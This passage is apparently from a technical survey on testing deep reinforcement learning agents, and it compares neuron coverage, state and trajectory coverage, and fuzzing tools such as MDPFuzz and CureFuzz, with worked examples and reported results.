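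The definition is also hard to apply outside simple tasks. On a real road another driver could swerve into the car at almost any moment, so hardly any state is safe in this strict sense. The natural remedy is to ask how much each decision lowered the chance of success.

### Judging a step by the value it loses

A mathematical result called the performance difference lemma gives an exact answer, and it is a serious objection to the view that only whole episodes can pass or fail. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The value that the action loses is $V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$, which is zero for the best action and positive for any worse one. For an episode that ends at step T, the lemma states that

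$$V^*(s_0) - V^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \bigl(V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\bigr)\right].$$

The left side is the agent's total shortfall from a given start, and the right side is the average sum of the losses at each step when the agent acts. The two are equal because $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the average of the next reward plus $V^*(s_{t+1})$. Substituting this into the sum cancels every $V^*$ after the first, which leaves $V^*(s_0)$ minus the average return.

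Suppose a drive earns 1 if the car arrives safely and 0 otherwise, so that $V^*$ is the best achievable chance of arriving. An agent takes three decisions in fog:

| Decision | Best chance before it | Best chance after it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| keeps its speed | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| pulls out to overtake a lorry | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| brakes hard | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

The agent has a 0.30 chance of arriving, and the three losses add up to its shortfall of 0.70. Overtaking accounts for most of the shortfall, while hard braking has a loss of zero even though it comes just before the crash. A tester with these numbers could judge each action separately.

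So it is possible to judge single steps. But the lemma does not make the older tests valid, because the loss at a step depends on everything that could happen afterwards, and a comparison with a label or another network's output does not measure that loss.

In practice, testers rarely know the optimal values. If they did, they could choose the action with the highest $Q^*$ in every state and would not need the agent. The agent's own estimates cannot replace the optimal values, because a deep Q-learning agent always takes the action with the highest estimated value. By those estimates, it never loses any value, even when it drives into a wall.

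A tester with a simulator can return to a step, try a different action, and let the same agent continue to see whether it still fails. This measures the loss from an action given how the agent itself drives afterwards, rather than assuming it drives optimally. The forced-steering experiment averaged such losses over randomly chosen frames, but measuring them step by step takes many reruns. Analysing one failed ten-second drive with 100 frames takes 50,000 reruns if the tester tries five alternative actions per frame and repeats each 100 times. Even then, if the agent fails about 30 percent of the time, the margin of error on each comparison is about 13 percentage points. Rerunning steps takes even more resources for language-model agents, where testers also try to trace a failed task to one step.

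### When no single step is to blame

Some failures have no single decisive action. Steinmetz and colleagues describe a task with two states, where the agent can either go straight to the goal or switch to the other state. Switching once is harmless because the goal is still one step away, but an agent that always switches never arrives, even though each of its decisions is part of some successful policy. With a limit of ten steps, the lemma assigns the whole loss to the tenth move, although that move is no different from the previous nine.

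A more realistic case is a car that drifts out of its lane by one degree. An optimal driver could correct the drift at almost any point, so none of the loss is attributed to the early steps, and all of it is attributed to the step after which it is too late to steer back. Repairing only that step would leave a car that runs along the edge of its lane. Replaying the drive with one different action doesn't help much either, because the agent goes back to drifting. Jain and colleagues found that changing one decision per run was not enough to guarantee safety for a considerable share of the bug states.

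For failures like these, a tester can change every decision of a certain kind at once. Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, extract simple rules from an agent's behaviour, such as "don't go north in Pac-Man if there is a wall to the north". They extend each rule by symmetry to the other three directions, force the agent to obey the extended set, and compare its average return with and without the rules. A significant improvement means that the agent learned something in one situation and failed to apply it in equivalent ones. (They call this the first metamorphic testing for reinforcement learning, but Eniser and colleagues' work came three years earlier.)

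Across six Pac-Man levels, between 8 and 16 percent of the rule sets revealed a weakness, compared with at most 4 percent for randomly generated rules. Across five driving tasks, the share was between 5 and 16 percent, but random rules did better in three of them. Since the significance test used a 5 percent threshold, the lowest of these figures could be due to chance.

Combining the useful rules gives stronger evidence. On the full-sized Pac-Man level with power capsules, the combined rules raised the average return from 1,590.5 to 2,013.6, while training for twice as long resulted in 1,552.4. The agent was therefore losing points it could have had, and the rules indicate the kind of decision responsible. But these returns are averages over many games, so a tester cannot use them to determine whether the agent could have avoided a particular failure.

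## Neuron coverage and episode outcomes

Testers have to decide when to stop testing. For supervised networks, some researchers proposed using neuron coverage to decide, but raising it did not reliably expose more errors in image classifiers. A single test of an agent is an episode that may contain hundreds of inputs, so testers have to count activated neurons differently. This may also change how useful the count is.

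### Counting neurons over time

Trujillo, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues (2020), in *Does Neuron Coverage Matter for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, defined one measure for a single moment and another for the whole history. The first is the share of neurons that are active at one step of one episode. The second, cumulative neuron coverage, is the share that have been active at least once so far:

$$\mathrm{CNC}(e,i) = \frac{|\{\,n \in N : n \text{ was active at some step up to step } i \text{ of episode } e\,\}|}{|N|}.$$

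Their printed formula would count a neuron again each time it is active, but their description makes clear that each neuron counts once. They also calculate both measures separately for each layer. Cumulative coverage never falls, and each additional step may raise it.

A small example shows how little an agent may have to do to score well. Suppose a Mountain Car network has four neurons that respond to the car's position x and velocity v, and the bottom of the valley is at x = −0.52:

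$$h_1 = \max(0,\,v), \quad h_2 = \max(0,\,-v), \quad h_3 = \max(0,\,x+0.52), \quad h_4 = \max(0,\,-0.52-x).$$

The agent never uses the engine. The car starts at rest at x = −0.45, rolls left through the bottom of the valley, slows on the far slope and rolls back.

| Moment | Active neurons | Coverage at this step | Coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| rolling left, right of the bottom | h₂, h₃ | 50% | 50% |
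| rolling left, past the bottom | h₂, h₄ | 50% | 75% |
| rolling back to the right | h₁, h₄ | 50% | 100% |

This takes about 40 steps. The car then rocks gently until time runs out, and the episode fails despite full coverage. An agent that builds up speed and reaches the flag also gets full coverage. Real networks have many more neurons, some of which respond only to unusual combinations of position and speed, so their coverage rises more slowly. But much of the rise still comes from the car simply moving around.

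Episode length also affects cumulative coverage. In Mountain Car, a failed run lasts the full 200 steps and a successful one ends earlier, so failed runs have more time to activate new neurons. In Cart-Pole, a fall ends the episode, so failed runs are usually shorter. Higher coverage might therefore be associated with failure in Mountain Car and success in Cart-Pole because of episode length, not because of anything about the networks.

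### Two networks on Mountain Car

Trujillo and colleagues measured coverage in two publicly available deep Q-networks for Mountain Car. Model A receives the state before and after an action and has four hidden layers, one of which only copies the layer before it, so those neurons seem to count twice. Model B receives one state and has two hidden layers. Each step cost a point, and reaching the flag earned 10. (Model A's original code had no bonus for the flag, and the car never learned to reach it.)

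Each model went through five rounds of 1,000 training episodes. For every training episode in which the car reached the flag, there were 20 test episodes, for a total of 37,260 for Model A and 74,240 for Model B. Model A therefore reached the flag in about 37 percent of its training episodes, and Model B in about 74 percent.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cumulative coverage in training | 95% | 86% |
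| Reduction in coverage from training to testing | 45% | 30% |
| Test episodes that reached the flag | 42% | 77% |
| Pearson correlation of coverage with return | −0.06 | −0.56 |
| Spearman correlation of coverage with return | −0.07 | −0.56 |

The Pearson correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, and the Spearman correlation compares only their rankings. For both models, episodes with higher coverage tended to have lower returns, though the correlation was close to zero for Model A.

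Model A had higher coverage than Model B in training but succeeded much less often. In testing, Model B, which drove better, had slightly higher coverage (a little under or around 60 percent, compared with about half for Model A). Because the comparison includes only two networks, and their designs differ, neither result is strong evidence of a link between coverage and success.

Coverage had no substantial positive correlation with the return in any layer of either model. The Pearson correlation ranged from −0.36 to 0.02 across Model A's layers and from −0.62 to −0.12 across Model B's. Trujillo and colleagues also noticed that the graph of coverage in the output layer had a similar shape to the graph of the return, but the correlations do not support the idea that success depended on that layer.

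Their explanation is that an agent exploring many different actions visits many states and activates many neurons, but most of those actions do not help it reach the flag. This is plausible for the start of training. However, the share of random actions began at 100 percent and decayed by 0.05 after each episode, to a minimum of 1 percent. If the decay was a subtraction, the share reached its minimum after 20 of the 1,000 episodes, and if it was a 5 percent reduction, after about 90. Most of the data therefore come from episodes in which the agent nearly always took the action it rated highest. It may still have behaved erratically while its estimates were changing, but that is a different explanation from exploration.

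Episode length could produce the same negative correlation. In this version of the task, the return depends only on the number of steps and whether the car arrives, so a low return means a long episode. If an episode's coverage includes every neuron that was active at any step, long episodes will tend to have higher coverage and lower returns regardless of what the network has learned.

Cumulative coverage during training is also hard to interpret because the weights change as the agent learns. A figure of 95 percent counts every neuron that was active in any of thousands of slightly different networks, even if no single network reached 95 percent. The large drop in coverage during testing is consistent with this, but a trained agent also visits fewer kinds of state, which could lower coverage.

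The study by Trujillo and colleagues is good evidence that a developer cannot use coverage to judge how well an agent has learned this one small task, but it leaves open whether coverage is useful in testing. When introducing their own testing tool, He and colleagues cite it among the work suggesting that neuron coverage may not help to generate tests for agents, which is more than the study can support. Trujillo and colleagues asked whether high coverage goes with high returns, whereas a tester is looking for low ones. If the correlation of −0.56 held for a finished policy, a search for high-coverage episodes would tend to find bad ones, which would be an argument for neuron coverage, but the confounding factors make that conclusion unsafe too.

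### Do high-coverage tests find more failures?

A direct test would be to run the same trained policy from many sets of starting configurations, with the same total number of steps for each set, and check whether the sets with higher neuron coverage produced more failures. Harel-Canada and colleagues did a similar test of image classifiers, using sets of images.

In *Bridging the Gap Between Models in RL*, Tappler and Lorber (2024) tested an agent that plays Super Mario Bros. They used model learning to build a Markov decision process that represents the game, selected test cases from this model in several ways, and compared the sets of tests by the failures they found and the neurons they activated. Intelligent selection found more failures but did not necessarily produce high neuron coverage.

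So a tester can find an agent's failures without activating an unusually large share of its neurons. This agrees with results from image classifiers, where attacks that barely changed coverage still succeeded almost every time. However, the comparison involves only one agent in one game, and its tests weren't chosen for their coverage. A search that deliberately raised coverage might still find failures the model-based tests missed.

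Some studies do report success with coverage-guided tools. *Coverage-guided fuzzing for deep reinforcement learning systems* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents one called DRLFuzz. Fuzzing means repeatedly altering test inputs and keeping the promising ones to alter again. DRLFuzz generally found 60 percent more failing cases than random search, and the failures were 4.6 to 14.1 percent more diverse, measured by the average distance between pairs of failing cases. Further training on the failures removed those caused by too little exploration in the original training.

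The improvement over random search cannot be credited to coverage alone, because DRLFuzz combines it with other information. As Guo and colleagues describe the tool, it gives priority to starting points that produced new coverage and a low return. It then alters them to increase the temporal-difference error, the gap between the network's estimate for a state and action and a second estimate based on what happened next:

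$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a).$$

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state and γ is a factor slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. Suppose the network estimates that an action is worth 5, the agent receives a reward of 1, and the best estimate in the next state is 2. With γ = 0.99, the second estimate is 1 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.98, so the gap is about 2. A large gap means that the network's estimates are inconsistent, often because it has had little training in that part of the task. A search that favours large gaps or low returns, neither of which random search uses, could find many failures without using coverage.

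Separating these influences requires running the tool with coverage switched off. Pang and colleagues did this for MDPFuzz, which measures coverage using sequences of states instead of neurons, and found many more crashes with coverage than without it. In a replicability study, Mazouni, Spieker, Gotlieb and Acher repeated the comparison on more tasks and settings, and the version without coverage did better in most cases. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a July 2026 comparison of five fuzzing methods, reports that studies in this area have used such different settings, baselines and measures that their results are hard to compare. These differences are another reason not to treat DRLFuzz's 60 percent as an estimate of what coverage contributes.

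### Can the old criteria handle sequences?

When Pang and colleagues designed MDPFuzz, they rejected neuron coverage and surprise adequacy, which measures how unusual an input's neuron outputs are. They gave several reasons, some stronger than others.

One difficulty is that episodes vary in length, while the number of neurons is fixed. Cumulative coverage can be calculated for an episode of any length, but it is hard to interpret because a longer episode can score higher without containing anything of interest. Surprise adequacy has a similar problem. If 99 frames of a drive each score 0.5 and one scores 5, the average is 0.545, which hides the unusual frame. Taking the highest score would reveal it, but longer episodes would again tend to score higher.

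They also point out that the space of possible sequences is too large to divide into sections easily. This is a serious problem for coverage of state sequences. Neuron coverage avoids it because the tester divides the neurons' outputs rather than the states.

A better objection is that the criteria treat each input separately, so cumulative coverage does not depend on the order of the inputs. In a pole-balancing task, the pole's swings might shrink from ten degrees to one in one episode and grow from one degree to ten in another. The two episodes pass through much the same states in roughly the opposite order, so a network that receives one state at a time will activate much the same neurons in both. Coverage will therefore be similar, even though the pole is settling down in the first episode and about to fall in the second.

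Researchers have since designed criteria that take time into account. Guo and colleagues describe FalsifAI, a 2023 tool for testing neural networks that control physical systems. Its instant neuron coverage counts neurons that are active at least once within a period of time, and its timed neuron coverage counts those that stay active without a break for a set duration. Suppose two neurons have these records over ten frames, where 1 means active:

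| Neuron | Record | Covered under instant coverage | Covered under a five-frame rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 | yes | no |
| q | 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 | yes | yes |

Both neurons are active in half of the frames, but only q is active for five frames in a row. This difference could matter for agents because their lasting errors are more dangerous than errors that cancel out. However, a neuron can also stay active for harmless reasons, such as a long straight road.

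Recurrent networks, which carry information from one input to the next, needed sequence criteria even earlier. Guo and colleagues describe DeepStellar, which simplifies such a network's internal states into a smaller set and measures how many of these states, and of the transitions between them, the tests reach. Pang and colleagues objected that DeepStellar needs a limited state space of reasonable size, which a driving agent may not have. Another tool, TESTRNN, measures whether parts of the network change sharply from one step to the next. Criteria can therefore account for order and time, but evidence is still missing that tests with higher scores on them find more failures in agents.

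Pang and colleagues' last reason for not using neuron coverage is that MDPFuzz is meant for black-box testing, where the tester cannot see the network's neurons. This rules out neuron coverage for someone testing another company's product, but a developer can inspect every neuron. Pang and colleagues recorded neuron activity themselves when they studied the crashes that MDPFuzz had found.

### Activity in crashing episodes

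That study produced the best evidence that an agent's neuron activity contains information about its failures. Pang and colleagues tested five models, including driving agents, an aircraft collision-avoidance system and a two-legged walker. In each, they compared neuron activity in episodes that led to a crash, normal episodes, and episodes with randomly altered starts. They used t-SNE to plot the activity at each step as a point in two dimensions, placing similar patterns close together. Points from the crashing episodes formed groups with a clear boundary, while points from the episodes with altered starts mostly mixed with the normal ones.

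They then built a detector that groups the recorded patterns into clusters and treats a new pattern as abnormal if it is too far from the normal clusters. They used 6,000 patterns, half from crashing episodes, and held back a random 20 percent for testing. The area under the curve (AUC) was above 0.78 for every model. AUC is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen abnormal pattern higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

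The figure for new episodes may be lower. A 12-hour search found between 81 and 162 crashes per model on average, so three searches would supply at most about 485. The 3,000 abnormal patterns must therefore include several steps from many of those crashes. If Pang and colleagues split the data by individual step, as their description suggests, the detector could have been trained on one moment of a crash and then tested on a nearly identical moment from the same crash. Holding back whole episodes for testing would avoid this.

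It is also unclear what the detector responds to. MDPFuzz selects for unusual sequences of states, so its crashes may produce unusual activity partly because of how the search chose them. Comparing them with equally unusual episodes that ended safely would help show whether this is the case. Also, in the last moments before a collision, the camera shows a fence or another car at close range, which will produce different activity from an open road whether or not the policy is faulty. The detector could still be a useful alarm if it goes off early enough for the car to brake.

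Testing a detector on a balanced sample overstates how often its alarms will be right in use, where abnormal steps are rarer. Suppose a detector catches 70 percent of abnormal steps and wrongly flags 5 percent of normal ones. If half of all steps are abnormal, 93 percent of its alarms are right, but if one step in 100 is abnormal, only 12 percent are.

The July 2026 comparison of fuzzing methods found that crashes from fuzzing could be used to build accurate safety monitors, and that these monitors worked well across methods. This is some evidence that a monitor need not be limited to the kind of crash that one search tends to produce.

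### Why a pattern can help when a count does not

These results are consistent with the poor results for neuron coverage, because counting active neurons discards most of the information in their values. In the four-neuron Mountain Car network, h₁ equals the car's speed when the car is moving right. Under the task's equations of motion, a car at full throttle must cross the bottom of the valley at a speed of at least about 0.037 units per step to reach the flag. If h₁ is 0.030 at that point, the car will fall short on this swing, but if h₁ is 0.045, it can reach the flag. Coverage with a threshold of zero records h₁ as active in both cases.

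A threshold of 0.037 would separate them, but to choose it, the tester would have to know what h₁ measures and how fast the car needs to go. In a large network, nobody knows what most neurons measure, and information about speed may be spread over many of them. The detector can use the sizes of all the outputs and which ones occur together. Finer criteria such as k-multisection coverage keep some information about size, but they combine the sections reached over all the tests, so they do not record which outputs occurred together.

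Neuron coverage can change even when the policy stays the same. Suppose each hidden neuron in a network outputs its weighted sum if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias doubles its output, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the effect on the rest of the network. The agent still takes the same action in every state, so the episodes and failures are the same. But an output that was 0.5 is now 1, so with a coverage threshold of 0.75, the neuron may go from uncovered to covered, which raises the network's coverage.

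The detector also has the advantage of having learned from episodes known to have ended in crashes, whereas neuron coverage uses no information about outcomes. Testers must first find enough failures by other means to train the detector, so it is of limited use in deciding when to stop testing. It is more useful afterwards, for recognising similar danger while the agent is running.

### Newer criteria for agents

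Guo and colleagues' survey of coverage research up to April 2025 lists only two sets of criteria made specifically for deep reinforcement learning. One is Trujillo and colleagues' neuron measures. The other, from Shi, Yin and Zheng in 2024, counts the states and actions that tests reach and does not use neurons.

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that testers of language-model agents have no widely accepted standard of test adequacy and rely on project-specific judgements. It similarly suggests measuring coverage of behaviour, such as patterns of tool use, trajectories and the contents of the agent's memory.

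*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) returns to a measure close to ordinary branch coverage. The agents it studies run inside a harness, the conventional code that passes tasks to the model, reads its replies and operates its tools. The study examines harness branches whose direction depends on the model. Existing tests fully covered half of the branches that act as policy guards (15 of 30), but only 18 percent of those that depend on generated content and 22 percent of those that depend on the agent's accumulated context. Coverage was lowest where a tester would have to recreate a situation that builds up as the agent runs, or try values from an open-ended range.

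Unlike a neuron, each of these branches is a specific place in the code, so an untested branch is a clear gap in the tests. But the measure covers only the harness. Tests could exercise both outcomes of every branch and still miss a task in which the model makes a bad decision and the harness carries it out correctly.

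## Coverage of states and trajectories, and mutation testing

Neuron coverage measures activity inside the network, but an agent fails in its environment, so testers also measure which situations the agent has been in. The simplest measure counts states. Most states consist of continuous numbers, so the tester divides the range of each number into b sections, or bins. If a state has d numbers, this produces a grid of $b^d$ cells, and state coverage is the share of them that the tests reach:

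$$\mathrm{SC}(T) = \frac{\text{number of cells that the tests in } T \text{ visit}}{b^{\,d}}.$$

An empty cell tells a tester more than an inactive neuron does. It might show, for example, that no test had the car moving fast near the edge of the road. But the result depends heavily on the number of bins. A Cart-Pole state has four numbers, so ten bins for each give 10,000 cells and a hundred bins give 100 million. One episode visits about 500 states at most, which could be 5 percent of the coarse grid but only 0.0005 percent of the fine one. When He and colleagues tested a CARLA driving agent with their tool CureFuzz, the tests covered 8.0 percent of the cells with 5 bins, 3.4 percent with 10 and 0.01 percent with 100. (Zolfagharian and colleagues' tool STARLA avoids a fixed grid by grouping states to which the agent gives similar Q-values.)

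Like neuron coverage, state coverage ignores order. Suppose a tester records only whether a car is on the left, in the centre or on the right of its lane. A car that drifts across the lane (left, centre, right) and one that swerves (left, right, centre) get the same coverage, because both visit all three positions.

Recording the car's sideways speed as well would distinguish these two drives. If the recorded state is complete and nothing is random, each state has only one successor under a fixed policy, so the order of states adds no information. Order matters when chance affects what happens next, or when the tester leaves out part of the state or rounds it into large cells.

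### The probability of a trajectory

Pang and colleagues built MDPFuzz around a measure of trajectory coverage that takes order into account. MDPFuzz estimates how probable a sequence of states is, given the sequences from earlier tests, and treats an improbable sequence as new. Estimating this probability directly would be infeasible because a model of whole episodes would have to handle too many numbers at once. In their CARLA task, an episode has 100 states of 17 numbers each, or 1,700 numbers in total.

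The Markov property makes the problem smaller. If the next state depends only on the present one, the probability of a sequence is the probability of its first state multiplied by the probability of each later state given the one before:

$$\Pr(s_0,\dots,s_M) = \Pr(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{M-1}\Pr(s_{t+1}\mid s_t) = \Pr(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{M-1}\frac{\Pr(s_t,s_{t+1})}{\Pr(s_t)} .$$

The last step uses the definition of conditional probability, so MDPFuzz needs only a measure of how common each state and each pair of consecutive states is.

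In the lane example, suppose earlier tests produced pairs of consecutive states in these proportions:

| Now | Next: left | Next: centre | Next: right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| centre | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| right | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

The probabilities of the two drives are

$$\text{left, centre, right:}\quad 0.20 \times \frac{0.10}{0.20} \times \frac{0.10}{0.60} \approx 0.017,$$

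$$\text{left, right, centre:}\quad 0.20 \times \frac{0.01}{0.20} \times \frac{0.10}{0.20} = 0.005.$$

With a threshold of 0.01, the value that Pang and colleagues used, the swerve counts as new and the drift does not.

Real states are continuous, so MDPFuzz replaces the table with two Gaussian mixture models. Such a model describes how densely data points fill a space by adding together K bell curves, each with its own centre $\mu_k$, spread $\Sigma_k$ and weight $\phi_k$:

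$$p(s) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \phi_k\, \mathcal{N}(s;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k).$$

One model estimates the density of single states, and the other estimates the density of pairs of consecutive states. The formula above combines these into a density for the whole sequence. In Pang and colleagues' illustration, a new sequence has a density of 0.008, which is below the threshold, so MDPFuzz keeps the sequence's starting configuration and updates both models. The same sequence then has a density of 0.048, and similar sequences will no longer count as new.

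The search keeps a pool of starting configurations. In each round it picks one, favouring those where a small change alters the return a lot, then changes it slightly and runs the episode. If the agent fails, MDPFuzz records the failure. Otherwise it adds the changed configuration to the pool if the return was lower than before the change or if the sequence was new. With the two mixture models, checking whether a sequence was new took 0.25 seconds however many sequences had come before, whereas comparing it with 1,000 earlier ones by distance took 54 seconds.

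A density is harder to use than the probabilities in the table, because it can exceed 1 and its size depends on the units of measurement. The formula also multiplies together one factor per step. If each factor is 0.9, the product after 100 steps is about 0.00003, and if each is 1.1, it is nearly 14,000. Mazouni and Gotlieb found that most values were close to either zero or infinity. Determinism may add to this, since the true conditional density is infinite at the only possible next state and zero everywhere else. A threshold then does little more than separate tiny values from huge ones, and episodes of different lengths are hard to compare. Averaging the logarithms of the factors would at least remove the direct effect of length.

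### MDPFuzz with and without coverage

In their own 12-hour comparison, Pang and colleagues got better results with coverage than without it. The version without coverage added a start to the pool only if the return fell. On the aircraft collision-avoidance system, the two versions performed similarly for four hours. The version without coverage then ran out of starts to try, while the full version found 37 more crashes. They also showed that the full version explored a larger region of states, but they drew that region with the same mixture models that had guided the search.

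Mazouni and Gotlieb's replicability study found serious bugs in the published code. In a task where several agents must reach landmarks without colliding, the pool stored the final states of episodes instead of their initial states. The code also capped each factor in the product at 1, so a sequence's density could never rise as the episode went on, and longer episodes tended to look newer. When Mazouni and Gotlieb fixed the bugs and repeated the experiment, the version without coverage found more failures in three of the four original tasks, all except driving.

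They then rewrote the tool from the published description and added Cart-Pole, Lunar Lander and Taxi, a grid world where the agent collects and delivers a passenger. Each method ran 5,000 tests on each of the seven tasks, with five repetitions (three for driving). Fixing the number of tests removed the advantage that faster methods have in a 12-hour run. Even so, the version without coverage found at least as many failures in every task. It found 33 percent more on driving and, on average, 175 percent more on aircraft collision avoidance, where its results varied widely between runs.

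Computing coverage also more than doubled MDPFuzz's total running time in every task except driving. Mazouni and Gotlieb tried three thresholds and 20 combinations of the mixture models' other settings, but none made the models worth using.

The paper does not explain why coverage reduced the number of failures found. One plausible reason is that it fills the pool with starts that lead to unusual but harmless episodes, leaving fewer tests for starts where the agent is already doing badly. In Lunar Lander, where the agent failed from about 0.5 percent of starts, the search did not beat random testing with or without coverage. A map made from four million starts showed that the failures were concentrated in certain regions, so a search that builds on earlier results should have been able to exploit this.

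These results are strong evidence against using this measure to find many failures. Mazouni and Gotlieb say more research is needed before extending the conclusion to other kinds of coverage.

### Is it fair to count failures?

Rewarding new sequences is meant to find different kinds of failure, which the number of failures does not measure. A developer learns more from 20 failures of ten different kinds than from 100 collisions with the same fence, so coverage might be useful even if it lowers the number of failures found.

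Mazouni and Gotlieb's data offer little support for this. They used t-SNE to plot the starts from which the agents failed. In four of the seven tasks, the failures found by all three methods were similarly spread. In driving and in the landmark task, random testing found the most widely spread failures, while both versions of MDPFuzz concentrated on particular clusters. In aircraft collision avoidance, each method found partly different failures. The plots are only a rough guide, because they reduce the 406 numbers in a driving start to two. They also show only where episodes began, and similar starts can lead to different failures.

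He and colleagues measured variety as well as number when they evaluated CureFuzz, which replaces the mixture models with a curiosity score. The score comes from two small neural networks of the same design. The target network T has random weights that never change. The predictor network P trains during the search to reproduce T's output for every state the tests visit. The prediction error for a state s is

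$$E(s) = \lVert T(s) - P(s) \rVert^2 .$$

T's outputs are arbitrary targets for P to learn. P learns to predict them well only for states like those it has seen often, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar state. An episode's score is the average error over its states. Apart from small changes while P is learning, this average does not depend on the order of the states, so the drifting car and the swerving car would get nearly the same score. CureFuzz also favours initial states that lead to low returns and those where a small change leads to a very different final state.

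He and colleagues ran CureFuzz for 12 hours on each of five systems, with five repetitions, and compared it with MDPFuzz and with CureFuzz without the curiosity score:

| System | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz | CureFuzz without curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, reinforcement learning | 120 | 295 | 46 |
| Driving, imitation learning | 86 | 181 | 53 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 183 | 268 | 46 |
| Several agents reaching landmarks | 52 | 85 | 29 |
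| Two-legged walker | 126 | 658 | 367 |

Removing curiosity from CureFuzz reduced the number of crashes by between 44 and 84 percent, so a reward for novelty can help a search. Speed may explain part of the difference between CureFuzz and MDPFuzz, since CureFuzz needed 0.008 seconds of analysis per test on the reinforcement learning driver and MDPFuzz needed 0.855. This comparison is less reliable than the one between CureFuzz with and without curiosity, because He and colleagues ran the MDPFuzz code that Pang and colleagues published, in which Mazouni and Gotlieb found the bugs.

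He and colleagues counted distinct crashes with the grid of states, treating all crashes in one cell as the same. On the reinforcement learning driver, CureFuzz's crashes occupied 10 cells and MDPFuzz's occupied 9 when the grid used 5 bins. With 100 bins, they occupied 89 and 30, so the size of CureFuzz's lead depended on the number of bins. A fine grid in a space with many dimensions can also put almost every crash in its own cell. In the landmark task, CureFuzz found about 85 crashes in about 85 cells, so the count of distinct crashes gave no more information than the plain count.

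### Measuring variety by behaviour

A tester can instead compare episodes by what the agent did. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) argue that testers should look for varied and informative failures rather than as many as possible. They describe each episode by two numbers, which for Lunar Lander are the spacecraft's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touches the ground. Dividing the range of each number into 50 bins gives a grid of 2,500 cells, and the tester counts how many contain at least one failure.

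Two search methods use this description. MAP-Elites keeps the start with the lowest return in each cell, then alters the starts it has kept to try to fill new cells and lower the returns in old ones. Novelty Search ignores the return and looks for behaviour unlike any it has already found. The experiments compared both methods with MDPFuzz and random testing on three tasks, with 5,000 tests per method and ten repetitions.

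On Lunar Lander, MAP-Elites filled 189 percent more failing cells than random testing, and Novelty Search filled 138 percent more. MDPFuzz did no better than random testing. However, MAP-Elites and Novelty Search also found up to 206 and 152 percent more failures, so most of the extra variety may come from having more failures. The comparison also favors MAP-Elites because it is designed to fill the same grid that is used to measure success. On the other two tasks, no method filled significantly more failing cells than random testing.

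Mazouni and colleagues also measured how far apart the final states were, using each state's average distance to its three nearest neighbours. This gave a different ranking. On Lunar Lander, the final states of the failures from MAP-Elites and Novelty Search were up to 30 percent closer together than those from random testing. They suggest that the spacecraft touched down in many different places but then slid and hit the same edge of the landscape. Whether these failures count as varied would then depend on whether one compares the landings or the final collisions.

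On Taxi, MDPFuzz found 27 percent fewer failures than random testing, but the final states of those failures were up to 50 percent further apart. A measure that favours variety over number would be expected to produce this pattern. But the experiment did not include MDPFuzz without coverage, so it is unclear whether coverage caused the difference. A smaller set of points also tends to have more distant neighbours even if it covers the same region, which would also make the numerous Lunar Lander failures look crowded.

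The choice of description affects how many failures the search finds, as well as the score. When Mazouni and colleagues tried four pairs of numbers as descriptions for the two-legged walker, Novelty Search found 90 percent more failures than random testing with one pair and about 20 percent fewer with another. MAP-Elites was more consistent and found more failures than random testing with all four pairs.

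Testers can avoid choosing two numbers by grouping whole trajectories. In *The Pursuit of Diversity*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) reduce the trajectories of all failed episodes to fewer dimensions, cluster them, and count each cluster as one unique failure. To avoid splitting failures too finely, they add a cluster only if it improves the separation between clusters by at least 20 percent.

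They used this to compare two searches that choose starts with a surrogate model. One looks only for likely failures, and the other, INDAGO-Nexus, also looks for varied starts. On the parking agent, INDAGO-Nexus found a median of 10 failures over 50 runs against 14.5 for the simpler search, but its failures fell into 7 clusters instead of 5, so which search did better depends on whether a tester counts failures or clusters. On DonkeyCar, INDAGO-Nexus found 5.5 clusters against 3, although the results varied widely between runs. On the humanoid robot, both searches typically found a single cluster, so looking for variety brought no benefit.

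### A comparison of fuzzers in 2026

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* compares the main tools under the same conditions. It tests one agent in each of Mountain Car, the two-legged walker and CARLA, with five repetitions of 12 hours each. It covers MDPFuzz, CureFuzz, random testing and three other methods. SeqDivFuzz ends an episode early if its states resemble those of earlier episodes. G-Model uses a generative network to produce unusual starting states. QDFuzz is the behaviour-based approach of Mazouni and colleagues.

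To exclude unsolvable starts, a failure counted only if a second, stronger policy succeeded from the same start. The table gives the average number of failures and the number of clusters that their trajectories formed, using Bartlett and colleagues' method:

| Method | Failures: Mountain Car | Failures: walker | Failures: driving | Clusters: walker | Clusters: driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 | 15.8 | 6.2 |
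| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 | 13.0 | 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 | 2.0 | 8.4 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 | 16.4 | 4.2 |

MDPFuzz found the most failures in all three tasks, but this does not show that the mixture models work well. The evaluation used an updated version of the tool because simpler guidance had often done better than the original coverage in the replicability study. According to the evaluation, MDPFuzz did best mainly because it was fast.

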